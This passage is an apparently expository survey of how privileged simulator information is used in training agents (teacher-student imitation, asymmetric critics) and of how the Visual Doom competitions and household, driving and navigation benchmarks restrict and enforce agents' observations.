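and reinforcement learning the weight $1-w$, where $\alpha$ is a setting that the developer chooses. In the two-door example, the auxiliary policy is split evenly between the doors before a look, while the teacher is certain. The measure of distance used in the paper's experiments, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives $d = \log 2$. If $\alpha$ is 4, the weight on imitation is $2^{-4}$, or about 0.06, so the student learns almost entirely from the reward and can discover that looking pays. Once it has looked, the auxiliary policy can match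 the teacher, $d$ falls to 0, and imitation takes over completely.

ADVISOR reached the full score of 1 in the four-door problem. It also helped in ordinary navigation tasks, which were not designed to expose the gap. On Habitat's task of reaching given coordinates, its SPL was 0.77, compared with 0.72 for a fixed mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning, 0.69 for imitation alone and 0.55 for reinforcement learning alone. The result was less clear in a search for household objects, where its SPL was slightly higher than that of reinforcement learning alone (0.14 against 0.13) but its success rate was slightly lower (29.9 percent against 31.6).

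Developers can change the teacher instead of changing how the student learns. Warrington and colleagues trained teacher and student together, so that the teacher adapted to what the student could follow. This requires a teacher that can learn, but many driving teachers are hand-written programs, so Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) rewrote one by hand in *LEAD*. The original teacher, a CARLA driver called PDM-Lite, used the exact positions and movements of other road users, including some that the student's sensors could not detect. A student copying it might see the car brake for no visible reason, or learn to pass through gaps that are safe only for a driver with perfect measurements.

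The new teacher ignores road users outside the student's camera view and traffic lights that aren't visible in it. It also drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain, brakes near visible hazards without waiting for a predicted collision, and leaves more room for oncoming cars at junctions. Nguyen and colleagues trained the same student network on the same amount of data from each teacher. They scored its driving out of 100 by multiplying the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. On Longest6 v2, a benchmark of routes about two kilometres long, the student's average score rose from 22.51 with the old teacher to 34.05 with the new one. On the much shorter routes of Bench2Drive, it rose only from 83.56 to 84.94.

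Both teachers scored 73 on Longest6 v2, so a teacher's own score is a poor predictor of how well its students will drive. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing information, because the new teacher is also more cautious. But that caution was part of the fix, since a student with imperfect measurements needs wider margins than a teacher with exact ones.

Nguyen and colleagues then gave the student more of the planned route and changed how its network used the route. With these changes, more data and additional sensors, their best student scored 62 on Longest6 v2, fairly close to its teacher. The gap was far wider in a town the student had not encountered in training, where it scored 4.04 on a version of the driving score adjusted for long routes, against 58.50 for PDM-Lite. They attribute much of the remaining gap to imitation itself, because small errors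 accumulate and the student has not learned to recover after leaving the route.

Whether imitation is the right choice also depends on how predictable the world is. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) compared it with reinforcement learning that had no privileged information, on a simulated walker, dog and humanoid. The students normally received the last three camera frames. When the simulated bodies carried out their motor commands exactly, DAgger gave the best results on all three and needed less computing time. As Song and colleagues added random noise to the motors of the dog and the humanoid, reinforcement learning began to outperform DAgger.

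Song and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation. When movement is predictable, each new frame rules out more of the possible states, so the student soon has almost the same information as the teacher. Random movements add uncertainty at every step, and older frames become less useful. In their model, the camera gives a misleading observation with probability at most $\delta$. If movement is predictable and the student remembers enough frames, the loss from imitation is roughly proportional to $\delta$. If movement is random, the mismatch between teacher and student can grow in proportion to $\delta H$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, and remembering more frames may not reduce it.

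They also found that simply training the teacher with more noise could improve the student. When the student had to act at a noise level of 0.2, some teachers trained with more noise produced better students than the teacher trained at 0.2, by a large margin for the humanoid and a small one for the dog. A likely reason is that a teacher used to noisy motors acts similarly in similar states, so a student that confuses two such states makes a smaller mistake. The advantage disappeared when the students' own environment had no noise. None of these tasks required the agent to look for information, so the results do not show that a noisier teacher would help with the two doors.

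### A critic in place of a teacher

Actor-critic methods train two networks rather than giving the agent an action to copy. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates $Q(s,a)$, the expected total reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The critic isn't needed after training, so Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, gave it the simulator's full state and gave the actor only camera images.

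At each step of training, the simulator renders an image $o_t$ of the state $s_t$, and the actor chooses an action $a_t$ from the image. The program stores the image and the state together. The critic learns to bring $Q(s_t, a_t)$ close to

$$r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, \pi(o_{t+1}))$$

where $r_t$ is the reward, $\pi(o_{t+1})$ is the action that the actor would choose from the next image, and $\gamma$, which was 0.98 in these experiments, makes later rewards count slightly less. The actor then learns to choose actions that the critic values highly. The state influences the actor's parameters through these values but never becomes one of its inputs. After training, the developers can throw the critic away, as *Simultaneously Learning Vision and Feature-based Control Policies for Real-world Ball-in-a-Cup* (2019) also points out.

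Pinto and colleagues trained agents in simulation and then ran them on a real robot arm, where they had no access to simulator state. The three tasks were picking up a block, pushing it forward and moving it to a target, and each agent had five attempts at each task. The agent with the privileged critic succeeded in all 15 attempts, and the agent whose critic received only images failed in all 15. A student trained with DAgger from a full-state expert picked up the block in three of five attempts and failed every attempt at the other two tasks. Five attempts per task are too few to estimate success rates precisely, but luck is unlikely to explain the difference between 15 successes and none.

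The privileged critic was not enough by itself. The agent also failed every attempt when Pinto and colleagues left out hindsight experience replay, a technique that treats a failed attempt as if the goal had been wherever the block ended up. Training it without random variation in textures, lighting and camera position had the same result.

Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, question how far these results extend. Pinto and colleagues' images showed virtually the whole workspace unobstructed, so the actor could in principle infer nearly everything the critic received. When the actor has to gather and remember information, a critic that receives only the state can give it misleading feedback.

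The two doors show how. Suppose that an agent early in training usually guesses, but opens the correct door whenever it has looked. Looking does not move the goal, so the state of the world is the same before and after. A critic that receives only the state has to give both moments the same value, which will be close to 0.5 because most episodes end in a guess. A common form of actor-critic training judges an action by its reward plus the change in the critic's value. Without discounting, the judgement on looking is

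$$-0.2 + 0.5 - 0.5 = -0.2$$

and training discourages it. If the critic also receives the agent's history, it can assign 0.5 before the look and 1 after it. The judgement becomes

$$-0.2 + 1 - 0.5 = +0.3$$

which is exactly the advantage of looking first over guessing.

Baisero and Amato show that for an agent with memory, the value of a state alone is generally not well defined, because the agent's next action depends on its history and the same state can follow histories of any length. For an agent that reacts only to its latest observation, the value exists under mild conditions but is usually biased, meaning that its average over the states compatible with a history differs from the true value of that history. The bias disappears if each observation such an agent receives identifies the state completely, which is close to the situation in Pinto and colleagues' experiments.

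Their remedy is to give the critic both the history $h$ and the state $s$. Its values then average out correctly, whatever the task and the agent's policy:

$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}_{s \mid h}\left[V(h,s)\right]$$

They compared the three kinds of critic on eight navigation tasks, with 20 training runs for each setting. Two of the tasks, called Heaven-Hell, resemble the two doors because the agent must visit a priest to find out which branch of a fork leads to heaven. Only the agents whose critic received both history and state learned to solve them. The state-only critic was competitive on one of the eight tasks, but on the others it failed, settled on poorer behaviour or became unstable.

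These results show that a critic with history and state is safe to use, but not why it speeds up learning. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025) partly explain this in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*. Their agent keeps only a summary $z$ of its history, such as the last few frames, and two different histories can leave it with the same summary. They call this aliasing. Let $b_t$ be the probabilities that the full history gives to each possible state, and $\hat b_t$ the probabilities given by the summary alone. For an agent in one of seven identical-looking corridors, the full history may identify the right one, while a summary containing only the current frame gives each corridor a probability of one seventh. The total variation distance between $b_t$ and $\hat b_t$ runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap, and here it is 6/7.

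Lambrechts and colleagues compare mathematical limits on the critic's error after a given amount of training. When the critic receives only the summary, the limit includes the term

$$\varepsilon_{\text{alias}} = \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left\| \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{km}\,\|\hat b_{km} - b_{km}\|_{\text{TV}} \,\Big|\, Z_0 = \cdot\right]\right\|_d$$

Here $m$ is the number of steps the critic looks ahead in each update, and the outer norm averages over the situations the agent encounters. The term adds up the distances between the two sets of probabilities over time, and the factor in front can be large (200 when $\gamma = 0.99$). When the critic receives the state as well as the summary, this term vanishes, while the other sources of error remain the same or take a similar form. A privileged critic should therefore help most when the agent's memory is poor, as it often is at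 the start of training.

The result covers only critics that are linear functions of fixed features, and only summaries that follow a fixed rule, whereas most current agents use deep networks that learn what to remember. Lambrechts and colleagues also point out that the actor may fit the critic's estimates less closely, because these now vary with a state that the actor does not receive. The error from this fit can be higher than with an ordinary critic.

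## The Visual Doom competitions of 2016 to 2018

From 2016 to 2018, the Visual Doom AI Competition allowed entrants to train their programs with everything ViZDoom could supply, but required the programs to play from the screen when they competed. The organizers, based mainly at Poznan University of Technology in Poland, had also built ViZDoom, so they could change the engine when a rule required it. They announced the results each year at the Computational Intelligence and Games conference (CIG).

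The organizers started the competitions because they were dissatisfied with the computer opponents in commercial shooting games. Wydmuch and colleagues argue that the methods behind these bots had not improved qualitatively in the 25 years since Doom, because the bots still needed to "cheat" by reading maps, object locations and characters' positions from the game's internal data. Most other game contests of the time also gave programs a high-level description of the game. Entrants in the StarCraft competition, for example, could concentrate on planning because their programs did not have to interpret images.

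### The rules year by year

In 2016, entrants could train their bots by any method, using their own maps, Doom's built-in bots and every feature of ViZDoom, including the depth buffer. During matches, however, ViZDoom's no-cheat flag filled the depth buffer with random noise. The rules page, Poznan University of Technology's *VDAIC 2016 @ CIG* (2016), listed using the buffer under "technically allowed but pointless". Entrants could still choose the picture's resolution and colour format, and switch off details such as the crosshair or particles.

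In 2016 the organizers had to hide only the depth buffer with noise, because ViZDoom had no labels or map buffer yet. The Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* (2026) date both to 23 December 2016, three months after the first contest. For the 2017 contest, the organizers allowed entrants to use the new buffers when preparing their bots but replaced them with noise during matches. Poznan University of Technology's *VDAIC 2017 @ CIG* (2017) also excluded the three variables that give the player's position, which would return "zeros or noise". The 2018 rules, on AIcrowd's *Visual Doom AI Competition 2018* (2018), kept these restrictions for the deathmatch and applied them to a new single-player track.

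| Year | Depth buffer during matches | Labels and map buffers during matches | Position variables during matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Random noise | Did not exist | No restriction on the rules page |
| 2017 | Random noise | Random noise | Zeros or noise |
| 2018 | Random noise | Random noise | Zeros or noise |

The ban on using the buffers in matches was clearer to outsiders than the permission to train on them. The 2017 rules page allowed "any technique" for developing a bot but did not mention training on the buffers. In *Questions for the Contest*, Pirchner (2017) asked the organizers in October 2017 whether an entry could include models trained on the labels and depth buffers, or whether it had to run on pixels "without any external models and knowledge". Organizer Wojciech Jaśkowski replied only that the contest was over. Wydmuch and colleagues' paper confirmed the following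 year that entrants could train on the buffers. By then, one of the most successful bots of 2017 had used engine labels in training.

### Which variables could a 2016 bot read?

The organizers gave conflicting accounts of which numerical game variables bots could use in 2016. The rules page allowed "ANY available game variable". Two years later, Wydmuch and colleagues wrote that bots could use only the screen buffer and the information on the game's status display, such as health and ammunition, and that the organizers blocked everything typically hidden from human players.

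The two accounts are compatible if no variable in the 2016 software revealed hidden information, or if the flag blocked such variables and the rules page did not mention it. There is some support for the first explanation in the Farama Foundation's release notes, which date the orientation and velocity variables to July 2017 but do not date the position variables. The 2017 rules page lists crouching, a delay before dead players return and the new version of ViZDoom as changes from 2016, but not the restriction on position. The organizers may have already blocked position in 2016, the position variables may have come with the new software, or the organizers may have left the change off the list.

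Access to exact position would have mattered most in the 2016 track on a known map, where it would have told a bot where it stood in a layout it had already learned. The organizers published the winning 2016 entries, F1 and IntelAct, as runnable packages in *Sample and Historical submissions for Visual Doom AI Competition 2017 at CIG2017* (2017), and their settings should show which variables they requested.

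By 2018, the written rules were also out of date. They excluded only the player's position, but ViZDoom could by then report orientation and velocity too. If the no-cheat flag already withheld both in 2018, as it does now, an entrant could have followed the rules and still built a bot that relied on an orientation reading that would be useless in a match.

Other variables may have given bots information that human players lack. A release in May 2018 added counters for hits scored and damage dealt, and the Farama Foundation's documentation does not mark these as blocked. Doom shows players no running total of damage, but a bot that fired a rocket around a corner could check the counter to learn whether it had hit someone. The rules pages do not give the version used in 2018, so it is uncertain whether any entrant had access to these counters.

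### Why noise?

The organizers could have made ViZDoom return an error, or nothing, when a bot asked for a forbidden buffer. Either choice can make the bot's software fail. Suppose an entrant trained a network on four image channels: red, green, blue and depth. The network cannot run on three, so the entrant would have to retrain it or write code to supply the fourth. Even a bot that ignores depth could crash because its author left a line requesting it in a configuration file. In a deathmatch, a crash also leaves the remaining bots with one fewer opponent to shoot.

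Noise avoids this because it has the same format as the real buffer. The bot receives an image of the expected size with values in the expected range, and its program keeps running. Nobody has to read the bot's code to find out whether it uses the buffer, because the buffer no longer contains anything useful. Let $h$ be everything the bot has received through permitted channels, $s$ the true state of the game and $n$ the noise. If the noise is independent of both, then

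$$P(s \mid h, n) = P(s \mid h)$$

so the bot can infer no more about the game with the noise than without it. The best achievable score is the same as if the buffer did not exist.

A bot that still relies on the buffer can do much worse than that best score, and how it fails depends on its design. A depth image at the default resolution has 76,800 pixels. If each pixel is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 255, about 6,000 will fall below 20, so a hand-written rule such as "turn away if any pixel is below 20" would trigger on every frame. A neural network that averages over patches of the image might behave quite differently. The average of an 8 by 8 patch would usually stay within about 10 of the middle value, 127.5, so the network might act as if a flat surface filled the view at medium distance, miss the doorway and walk into the wall. With noise in the labels buffer, a bot would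 detect objects all over the screen.

Zeros can be more misleading than noise because zero is a valid coordinate. A bot that reads its position as (0, 0, 0) on every frame could act as if it were standing still at the map's origin and keep trying to free itself from an obstacle.

The disadvantage of noise is that it produces no error message to show the entrant what went wrong. A bot that depends on a noisy buffer just plays badly, and nobody can tell from the results table whether it lacked skill or its usual input. Entrants could protect themselves by testing with the flag on. The organizers also held practice rounds, but most 2016 participants skipped them, and in 2017 an elimination round became compulsory. A bot could also check whether neighbouring depth values vary smoothly, as they do on real surfaces, and switch to a picture-only policy when they do not. The rules would allow this,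 since the bot would still be using only permitted information.

### Running other people's bots

The organizers ran the matches themselves. In 2016 they installed each entry by hand on a separate computer, which Wydmuch and colleagues describe as strenuous for a small team. From 2017, entrants submitted their bots as Docker images, packages that contain a program and the software it needs. A separate, non-playing host process enforced the map choice, the ban on crouching and the game flags, according to Poznan University of Technology's *VDAIC 2017 @ CIG Submission* (2017).

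Docker solved the installation problem, but it gave entrants control over more of the software. The submission guidelines include an instruction for copying a game file into the ViZDoom library inside the entrant's image, so each team supplied its own copy of that library. A team that altered its copy might have been able to keep the real buffers. Such a change was plausible, since Lample and Chaplot had modified the engine to collect training data for Arnold. The guidelines describe no check on the library, although they include a request for a short description of how each bot worked. Wydmuch and colleagues report no tampering of this kind.

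Bots might also have obtained privileged information from the file of maps, which the organizers placed in each submission's directory before building the image. If the final version of the file contained the secret maps, a bot could have opened it and read the layout without using any buffer. The rules barred bots from "tinkering with the file system" outside their own directory, but this did not clearly cover a file inside it.

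### Results in 2016

The 2016 and 2017 contests had two tracks, one on a known map and one on unknown maps. In 2018, a single-player track replaced the known-map track. A bot's score was its number of frags, meaning opponents killed minus suicides. The game ran in real time at 35 frames per second, so a slow bot missed frames.

The 2016 contest on the known map had 12 ten-minute matches, and every bot started with a rocket launcher. Nine bots entered, but ViZDoom allowed only eight players at once, so each bot sat out at least one match. F1, from Facebook AI Research, won with 559 frags, ahead of Arnold with 413. Match results from Poznan University of Technology show that F1 scored higher in nine of the ten matches that both bots played. F1's developers trained it by reinforcement learning against gradually stronger opponents on larger maps.

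The other track had four matches on each of three unseen maps, where bots started with pistols and had to find better weapons. IntelAct, from Intel Labs, won with 256 frags to Arnold's 164. It learned to predict how each action would change measurements such as health and ammunition, and chose the action with the best predicted combination. On the second map, IntelAct's many suicides left it with 32 frags to Arnold's 36, although Wydmuch and colleagues write that it significantly surpassed its competitors on all the maps.

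| Contest | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, known map | F1, 559 | Arnold, 413 | Clyde, 393 |
| 2016, unknown maps | IntelAct, 256 | Arnold, 164 | TUHO, 51 |
| 2017, known map | Marvin, 248 | Arnold2, 245 | Axon, 215 |
| 2017, unknown maps | Arnold4, 275 | YanShi, 273 | IntelAct, 221 |
| 2018, unknown maps | Marv2in, 342 | AWM, 246 | CVFighter, 234 |

Some of the differences in the bots' results had little to do with perception. Arnold was hardcoded to crouch constantly, which let it avoid many projectiles because no bot could aim up or down. It died five times in the unknown-map track, compared with 83 times for IntelAct. The organizers disabled crouching the next year.

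Scores from different years are not comparable. The organizers entered the same F1 bot again in 2017 as a baseline, and its average on the same known map fell from about 51 frags per match to about 16. It faced stronger opponents, and dead players now had to wait ten seconds before returning, which left fewer targets. Someone comparing the two averages could easily mistake the fall for an effect of stricter observation rules.

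### YanShi: detection apart from planning

In 2017, Marvin won on the known map and Arnold4 won on the unknown ones. Marvin's developer, Ben Bell, first trained it on recordings of human games. Marvin collected far more medikits and armour than its rivals, though it was not especially accurate. Arnold4 beat YanShi by two frags; YanShi had the same number of kills but had killed itself twice.

YanShi is the most instructive entry on privileged information because its four authors explicitly separated perception from planning. The perception part included a region proposal network, a neural network that draws boxes around likely objects in an image. They trained it to find enemies and items using images that the ViZDoom engine had labeled. TUHO, which placed third on the unknown maps in 2016, had also used an enemy detector, but its authors had labeled the training examples by hand.

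During a match, YanShi's detector had to find the objects in the picture. A second component used SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping) to estimate the bot's position while building a map of its surroundings. YanShi therefore estimated much of what the no-cheat flag withheld, with the detector replacing the labels buffer and SLAM replacing the map and the position variables. Unlike the engine's records, these estimates could be wrong.

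For planning, the agent used Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by trying many possible action sequences, and hand-written rules for scanning the surroundings, dodging and getting out of corners. It combined these with code from the 2016 winners, using F1's for the known map and IntelAct's for the others. An aiming routine pointed the weapon at whatever the detector found, including targets above or below.

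The organizers measured detection precision, the share of a bot's attacks that it made while another player was visible. On the unknown maps, YanShi scored 76.4 percent and IntelAct, the next highest, scored 60.0 percent. People score close to 100 percent. YanShi, which had borrowed IntelAct's code, also beat it by 273 frags to 221.

This improvement does not show how much the detector helped, because YanShi added a detector, a map, a search method and new rules all at once. In the known-map track, YanShi's detection precision was only 41.3 percent, the second lowest of the nine bots, and it scored slightly fewer frags than F1, whose code it used in that track (158 against 164). That comparison does not isolate the value of any one addition either.

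The organizers never scored a bot both with and without the buffers, so the contests do not show how much privileged information would have raised a score. Turning off the flag would not help the published bots that learned to play from pictures alone, but YanShi's design would allow a better test. A researcher could replace the detector's boxes with the engine's exact ones and keep the planner unchanged. Any change in frags would then come from detection errors.

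Doom's built-in bots are the closest thing to an opponent with privileged information. They presumably read the game's internal data, like the commercial bots that the organizers criticized, yet the best entries of 2016 beat them easily. So access to the game's data does not guarantee good play. But these results are weak evidence of how much the data helps, because the built-in bots were old hand-written programs and their opponents were trained networks.

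The contests also did not measure the gap between bots and people. Wydmuch and colleagues report that one of them could consistently defeat every 2017 bot, with some effort. Michał Kempka, another organizer, described the games against people as "nothing rigorous" in the discussion that followed Wydmuch's *CIG 2017 Competition Results* (2017). The bots' weaknesses included firing at walls and forgetting opponents who had left the screen. A depth buffer might have reduced the first problem, but it shows only the current frame, so it would not have fixed the second, which is a failure of memory.

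### The 2018 finals and a misplaced starting point

In 2018, 33 teams submitted 152 agents to the deathmatch track. The organizers matched the best three against earlier leaders on ten new maps, and all three finished ahead of the earlier bots. AIcrowd reported that Marv2in, Ben Bell's new entry, scored 342 frags, while Arnold4 scored 128, YanShi 117 and IntelAct 95. Among the earlier bots, the newer ones scored higher. The restrictions on buffers and position were the same as in 2017, so a looser observation rule cannot explain the new agents' lead over Arnold4 and YanShi.

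In the single-player track, bots had to finish randomly generated levels as quickly as possible, with a limit of five minutes per level. Wydmuch (2018) explained in *CIG 2018 Re-evaluation of Track 1* why the organizers had to rerun the final. He had first tested the wrong agent for TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University and Tencent AI Lab, and it failed every level. The correct agent finished three levels quickly but could not leave the starting room on the others. The team had hardcoded an exit routine for an agent starting directly in front of the doors. But the organizers' recording program joined each game as an invisible second player, which shifted the agent's starting position slightly to the right.

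Wydmuch found that most submissions struggled with the starting room, so he removed its doors and front wall from six of the ten maps and ran all four finalists again. TSAIL moved from last place to first, with a total of 25.34 minutes compared with 29.86 for DoomNet, the original winner. The observation rules and the information in the buffers were the same in both runs.

The repeat also happened to show how much a bot's time could vary by chance. On the sixth map, which Wydmuch had not altered, the bot from another Tsinghua team took 3.88 minutes in the first final and 0.48 in the second, according to the Poznan University of Technology results. Because that bot's time varied by more than three minutes on one unchanged map, TSAIL's lead of four and a half minutes over DoomNet across ten maps is weak evidence that its bot was better.

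## Observation rules in household, driving and Minecraft benchmarks

The Visual Doom organizers controlled both the simulator and the matches. Organizers of other benchmarks forbid much the same information but often control less of the scored run. The table lists five benchmarks, roughly from weakest to strongest enforcement.

| Benchmark | May entrants use extra simulator data in training? | Agent's inputs at evaluation | Who runs the scored episodes? |
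|---|---|---|---|
| ALFRED | Yes | Colour images and written instructions | Entrants; a server replays the actions |
| CARLA Leaderboard 2.1 | In practice, yes | Sensors from a fixed list, plus a road map in one track | Organizers |
| Habitat 2020 | No stated limit | Colour and depth images, plus position and heading in one task | Organizers, on scenes that entrants never receive |
| BEHAVIOR 2026 | Yes | Colour and depth images, proprioception | Entrants on public instances; organizers on hidden ones, for the top teams |
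| MineRL BASALT 2022 | No | Whatever the supplied interface returns | Organizers, who also retrain potential winners |

BEHAVIOR fits this order least well because entrants produce most of its published scores on their own computers, but its final evaluation separates the agent from the simulator more thoroughly than CARLA's does.

### ALFRED: declaration and replay

ALFRED tests whether an agent can follow written instructions for household tasks in the AI2-THOR simulator. Its leaderboard rules allow only colour images and language as inputs in the test scenes, and prohibit depth, object masks and other simulator metadata. During training, entrants may use such data for auxiliary losses, which train the agent on extra prediction tasks, such as predicting the enemy flag that Lample and Chaplot used in Doom.

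Entrants run their own agents in the test scenes. A script saves each agent's actions to a file, and the organizers' server replays them to calculate the score. Entrants must also state what additional sensory information, if any, the agent used at test time. The rules already forbid using such information. The question may reveal that an entrant misunderstood the rule, but only if the entrant answers honestly.

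The replay cannot check that answer. AI2-THOR's replay is deterministic, so each state depends only on the previous state and the action:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

The score therefore depends on the starting state and the list of actions, $G(s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{T-1})$, and not directly on the observations $o_t$. Suppose two agents have to fetch a mug from a closed cabinet. One reads the mug's coordinates from the metadata, and the other has learned that mugs are usually in cabinets. If both walk to the same cabinet and open it, they submit identical files and get identical scores. A person at a keyboard could also have produced that file.

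Replay does prevent other kinds of cheating, such as claiming a success that the actions do not produce. The Embodied AI Workshop's *Generalist Language Grounding Agents Challenge*, a 2023 contest that used ALFRED, limited agents to 1,000 steps and 10 failed actions. Entrants gained nothing by changing these limits in their local script, because the server used its own settings.

ALFRED agents select an object by marking its pixels. If the file preserves these masks, perfect outlines in every frame could suggest that the agent used privileged simulator information. But a cheating entrant could roughen the edges, and a good vision system also draws close outlines.

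For the 2023 contest, the organizers added disqualification as a penalty and required winners to submit a private technical report and undergo a "quick code inspection". Inspectors could find a line that reads the depth image, but they would also have to run the code to establish that it had produced the submitted actions. The contest's other half, which used a dataset of household dialogues called TEACh, had even weaker checks. Its leaderboard was not ready, so entrants tested their agents locally and emailed in their success rates.

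### CARLA: a fixed list of sensors

CARLA's organizers run the submitted driving agents. Each agent requests its sensors in code, and CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* sets a maximum for each type: eight colour cameras, two laser scanners, four radars, and one each of a satellite positioning receiver, a motion sensor and a speedometer. The list has no depth or segmentation camera. Agents in the separate MAP track can also request a detailed road map, which arrives as a text string they must interpret themselves.

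CARLA's *Get started with Leaderboard 2.1* states that setup fails if an entrant requests an unlisted sensor, misspells a sensor's name, requests too many sensors, or places one more than three metres from the car along any axis. Unlike the noise in Doom's buffers, these failures are immediately obvious to the entrant. The distance limit also helps keep out privileged information. A colour camera is a permitted type of sensor, but the view from one 50 metres above the car would be close to the overhead map that Chen and colleagues gave only to their privileged teacher.

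The list controls only what reaches the agent through the official interface. The agent is a Python class that the leaderboard program loads, and it uses CARLA's own library to build its steering commands. Its code may be able to get the position of every other car directly from the simulator, without requesting any sensor. CARLA therefore also bans "planners or any type of ground truth" and threatens to reject offending entries and ban the teams. Under CARLA's *Terms and conditions* (2020), the organizers may review and analyse each submitted Docker image, so they can look for such code, but they do not have to review every entry.

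The written ban is also unclear about world coordinates. The 2020 terms name them as privileged information, yet Leaderboard 2.1 gives every agent its route in both satellite and world coordinates. An agent that reads the world coordinates would violate the terms if the organizers applied them literally. The organizers probably meant to stop agents from asking the simulator for the exact position of the car or of other road users.

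The ban on planners also does not distinguish training from evaluation. Read strictly, it would exclude a student that learned from a privileged teacher, but the organizers' own tools suggest that it applies only to the submitted agent. They supply recordings of perfect drives, with a script that lets entrants record whatever sensors they choose, because the built-in driving programs that entrants had previously used to collect training data cannot handle the newer traffic scenarios. The objection to using those programs for training is therefore that they drive too badly.

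### Habitat: scenes that entrants never receive

In the 2020 challenge described by Habitat (2020), entrants uploaded their agents as Docker containers, and the organizers ran them on a rented Amazon server. ALFRED entrants could open a test scene and turn on the depth image or print the object list, but Habitat entrants could not, because they received only the training and validation scenes.

Both Habitat tasks gave agents a colour and depth camera but no map. Agents that searched for objects also received their exact position and heading relative to the start, but agents that navigated to given coordinates no longer did. The challenge page sets no limit on the information developers could use in training.

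Keeping the scenes secret protects them only until the run begins. If the agent's container also holds the simulator, the agent might be able to open the scene files, as with the map file in the Doom contests, or call the simulator's functions. To prevent this, the organizers would need to inspect the agent's code or restrict what it can access, as in CARLA.

Scores can also reveal information about hidden scenes. The public leaderboard was open from 2 March to 31 May and accepted ten agents a day from each team, so a team could collect about 900 scores and use them to tune its agent, one setting at a time, to houses it had never seen. The organizers limited this by deciding the winners on a separate part of the test set, where they allowed each team only five submissions and kept the results secret until the workshop.

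### BEHAVIOR's change of rules

Stanford's 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge had two tracks. Agents in the standard track received colour, depth, proprioception (the robot's sense of its own joints) and ground-truth segmentation, which works like Doom's labels buffer. They could not receive object states or the robot's global pose. According to the challenge's *Dataset* page, the training data included a table linking the segmentation's object numbers to names like "table1" and "chair2".

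In the privileged track of the BEHAVIOR Challenge, entrants could query the simulator for anything. The organizers' sample code looked up the pose of every task-relevant object in every frame. Only three of the 18 entries on the *Challenge Leaderboard* competed in this track.

The 2026 contest has a single track with colour, depth and proprioception, so the robot must do its own segmentation. Developers may still train on privileged information. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the second-placed team's report, states that the raw recordings of the human demonstrations contain the states of the robot and objects at every step. Entrants can replay these recordings to generate any other view, including the segmentation that the agent no longer receives.

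### The policy server

BEHAVIOR runs the simulator and the agent as separate programs. At each step, the evaluator collects the observations and sends them over a network connection to a policy server, the program that contains the agent. The server returns numerical commands for the robot's base, torso, arms and grippers. The evaluator then applies these commands and advances the simulation.

The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Submission Guidelines* allow teams to submit an agent for the final evaluation in two ways. Teams can supply a Docker image, which the organizers run with the simulator outside it, or they can run the agent on their own machines and give the organizers an internet address with at least 50 ports, so that many episodes can run at once. In both cases, the agent cannot query the simulator directly during the organizers' run and receives only the simulator information that the evaluator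 includes in its messages.

The connection cannot reveal how the server chooses its actions. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that used one trained network for most tasks but assigned 14 to a coding agent based on the language model GPT-6 Astra. The coding agent began each episode from a frozen copy of its practice session on training instances. The rules allow this because they permit any type of policy, including one that queries a language model. But an organizer watching the messages would see only observations going out and robot commands coming back, as with an ordinary neural network.

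The time limits are long enough for a person behind the server to steer the robot. A reply may take up to 600 seconds, and the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) allows an average of one second per simulation step, although each step covers only a thirtieth of a second of simulated time. The parallel episodes make human control impractical, since a team would need dozens of operators at once. The system built by He and colleagues handled 100 ports during the final evaluation, averaging more than two frames per second on each.

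### The wrapper and the people who read it

The wrapper is the most sensitive code because it helps determine what the evaluator's messages contain, and the agent depends on those messages. The official 2026 wrapper is very short. According to the *wrappers* page for OmniGibson, BEHAVIOR's simulator, it requests colour and depth from the cameras when the simulator creates the robot. It has no code for removing anything else. A separate setting in OmniGibson's *eval_utils* leaves out observations about the task's state.

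The 2025 evaluator did not filter the messages either. The code in OmniGibson's *eval* added the task's number and the cameras' poses relative to the robot to the complete set of observations, then passed everything to the agent. It withheld the simulator's "info" dictionary, which it used to count successes. Because it did not check the observations against a list of permitted ones, the agent would also have received anything that a wrapper added.

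Entrants may write their own wrappers, and a wrapper has access to the whole simulated environment. Privileged-track teams used this access legitimately in 2025, but the software would not have stopped a standard-track team from looking up an object's position with the same line of code. The organizers therefore require every team to submit its wrapper, and they read the code by hand to check that it passes on only permitted observations and does not teleport the robot or alter objects.

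An inspector should easily spot a line that fetches the position of the target cup, but forbidden data is harder to catch when its name sounds permissible. OmniGibson treats the robot's wheeled base as a set of virtual joints, and the "joint positions" of that base are its x coordinate, its y coordinate and its rotation. The rules permit a robot's sense of its own joints but forbid its global pose, and these three values describe where the robot is and which way it faces. An older list of 256 robot measurements included the base's rotation, according to *B1k Recovery*, the description of a dataset derived from BEHAVIOR. The 61 measurements in the 2026 demonstrations include the base's velocity but not its position. Entrants can still choose their own proprioceptive measurements in the robot's configuration file, so the inspector has to know what each one means.

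A wrapper could also hide privileged information inside a permitted image. The three colour values of one pixel hold 24 bits, enough for two coordinates with 4,096 levels each. In a house 20 metres across, that would locate a cup to within about 5 millimetres. BEHAVIOR's colour images have a fourth value per pixel, which most image formats use for transparency, so the wrapper could store the coordinates there without changing any visible colour. The inspector would have to notice this in code that appears to resize or convert images.

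In 2026, Stanford let teams replace the standard robot and configure its sensors, but the rules set no limits like CARLA's on the number and placement of cameras. Observations from a camera on a very tall mast would still count as "onboard". Every team must submit a configuration file, so the organizers could find the mast, but they would have to decide whether it was fair without a written limit.

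### Public scores and hidden instances

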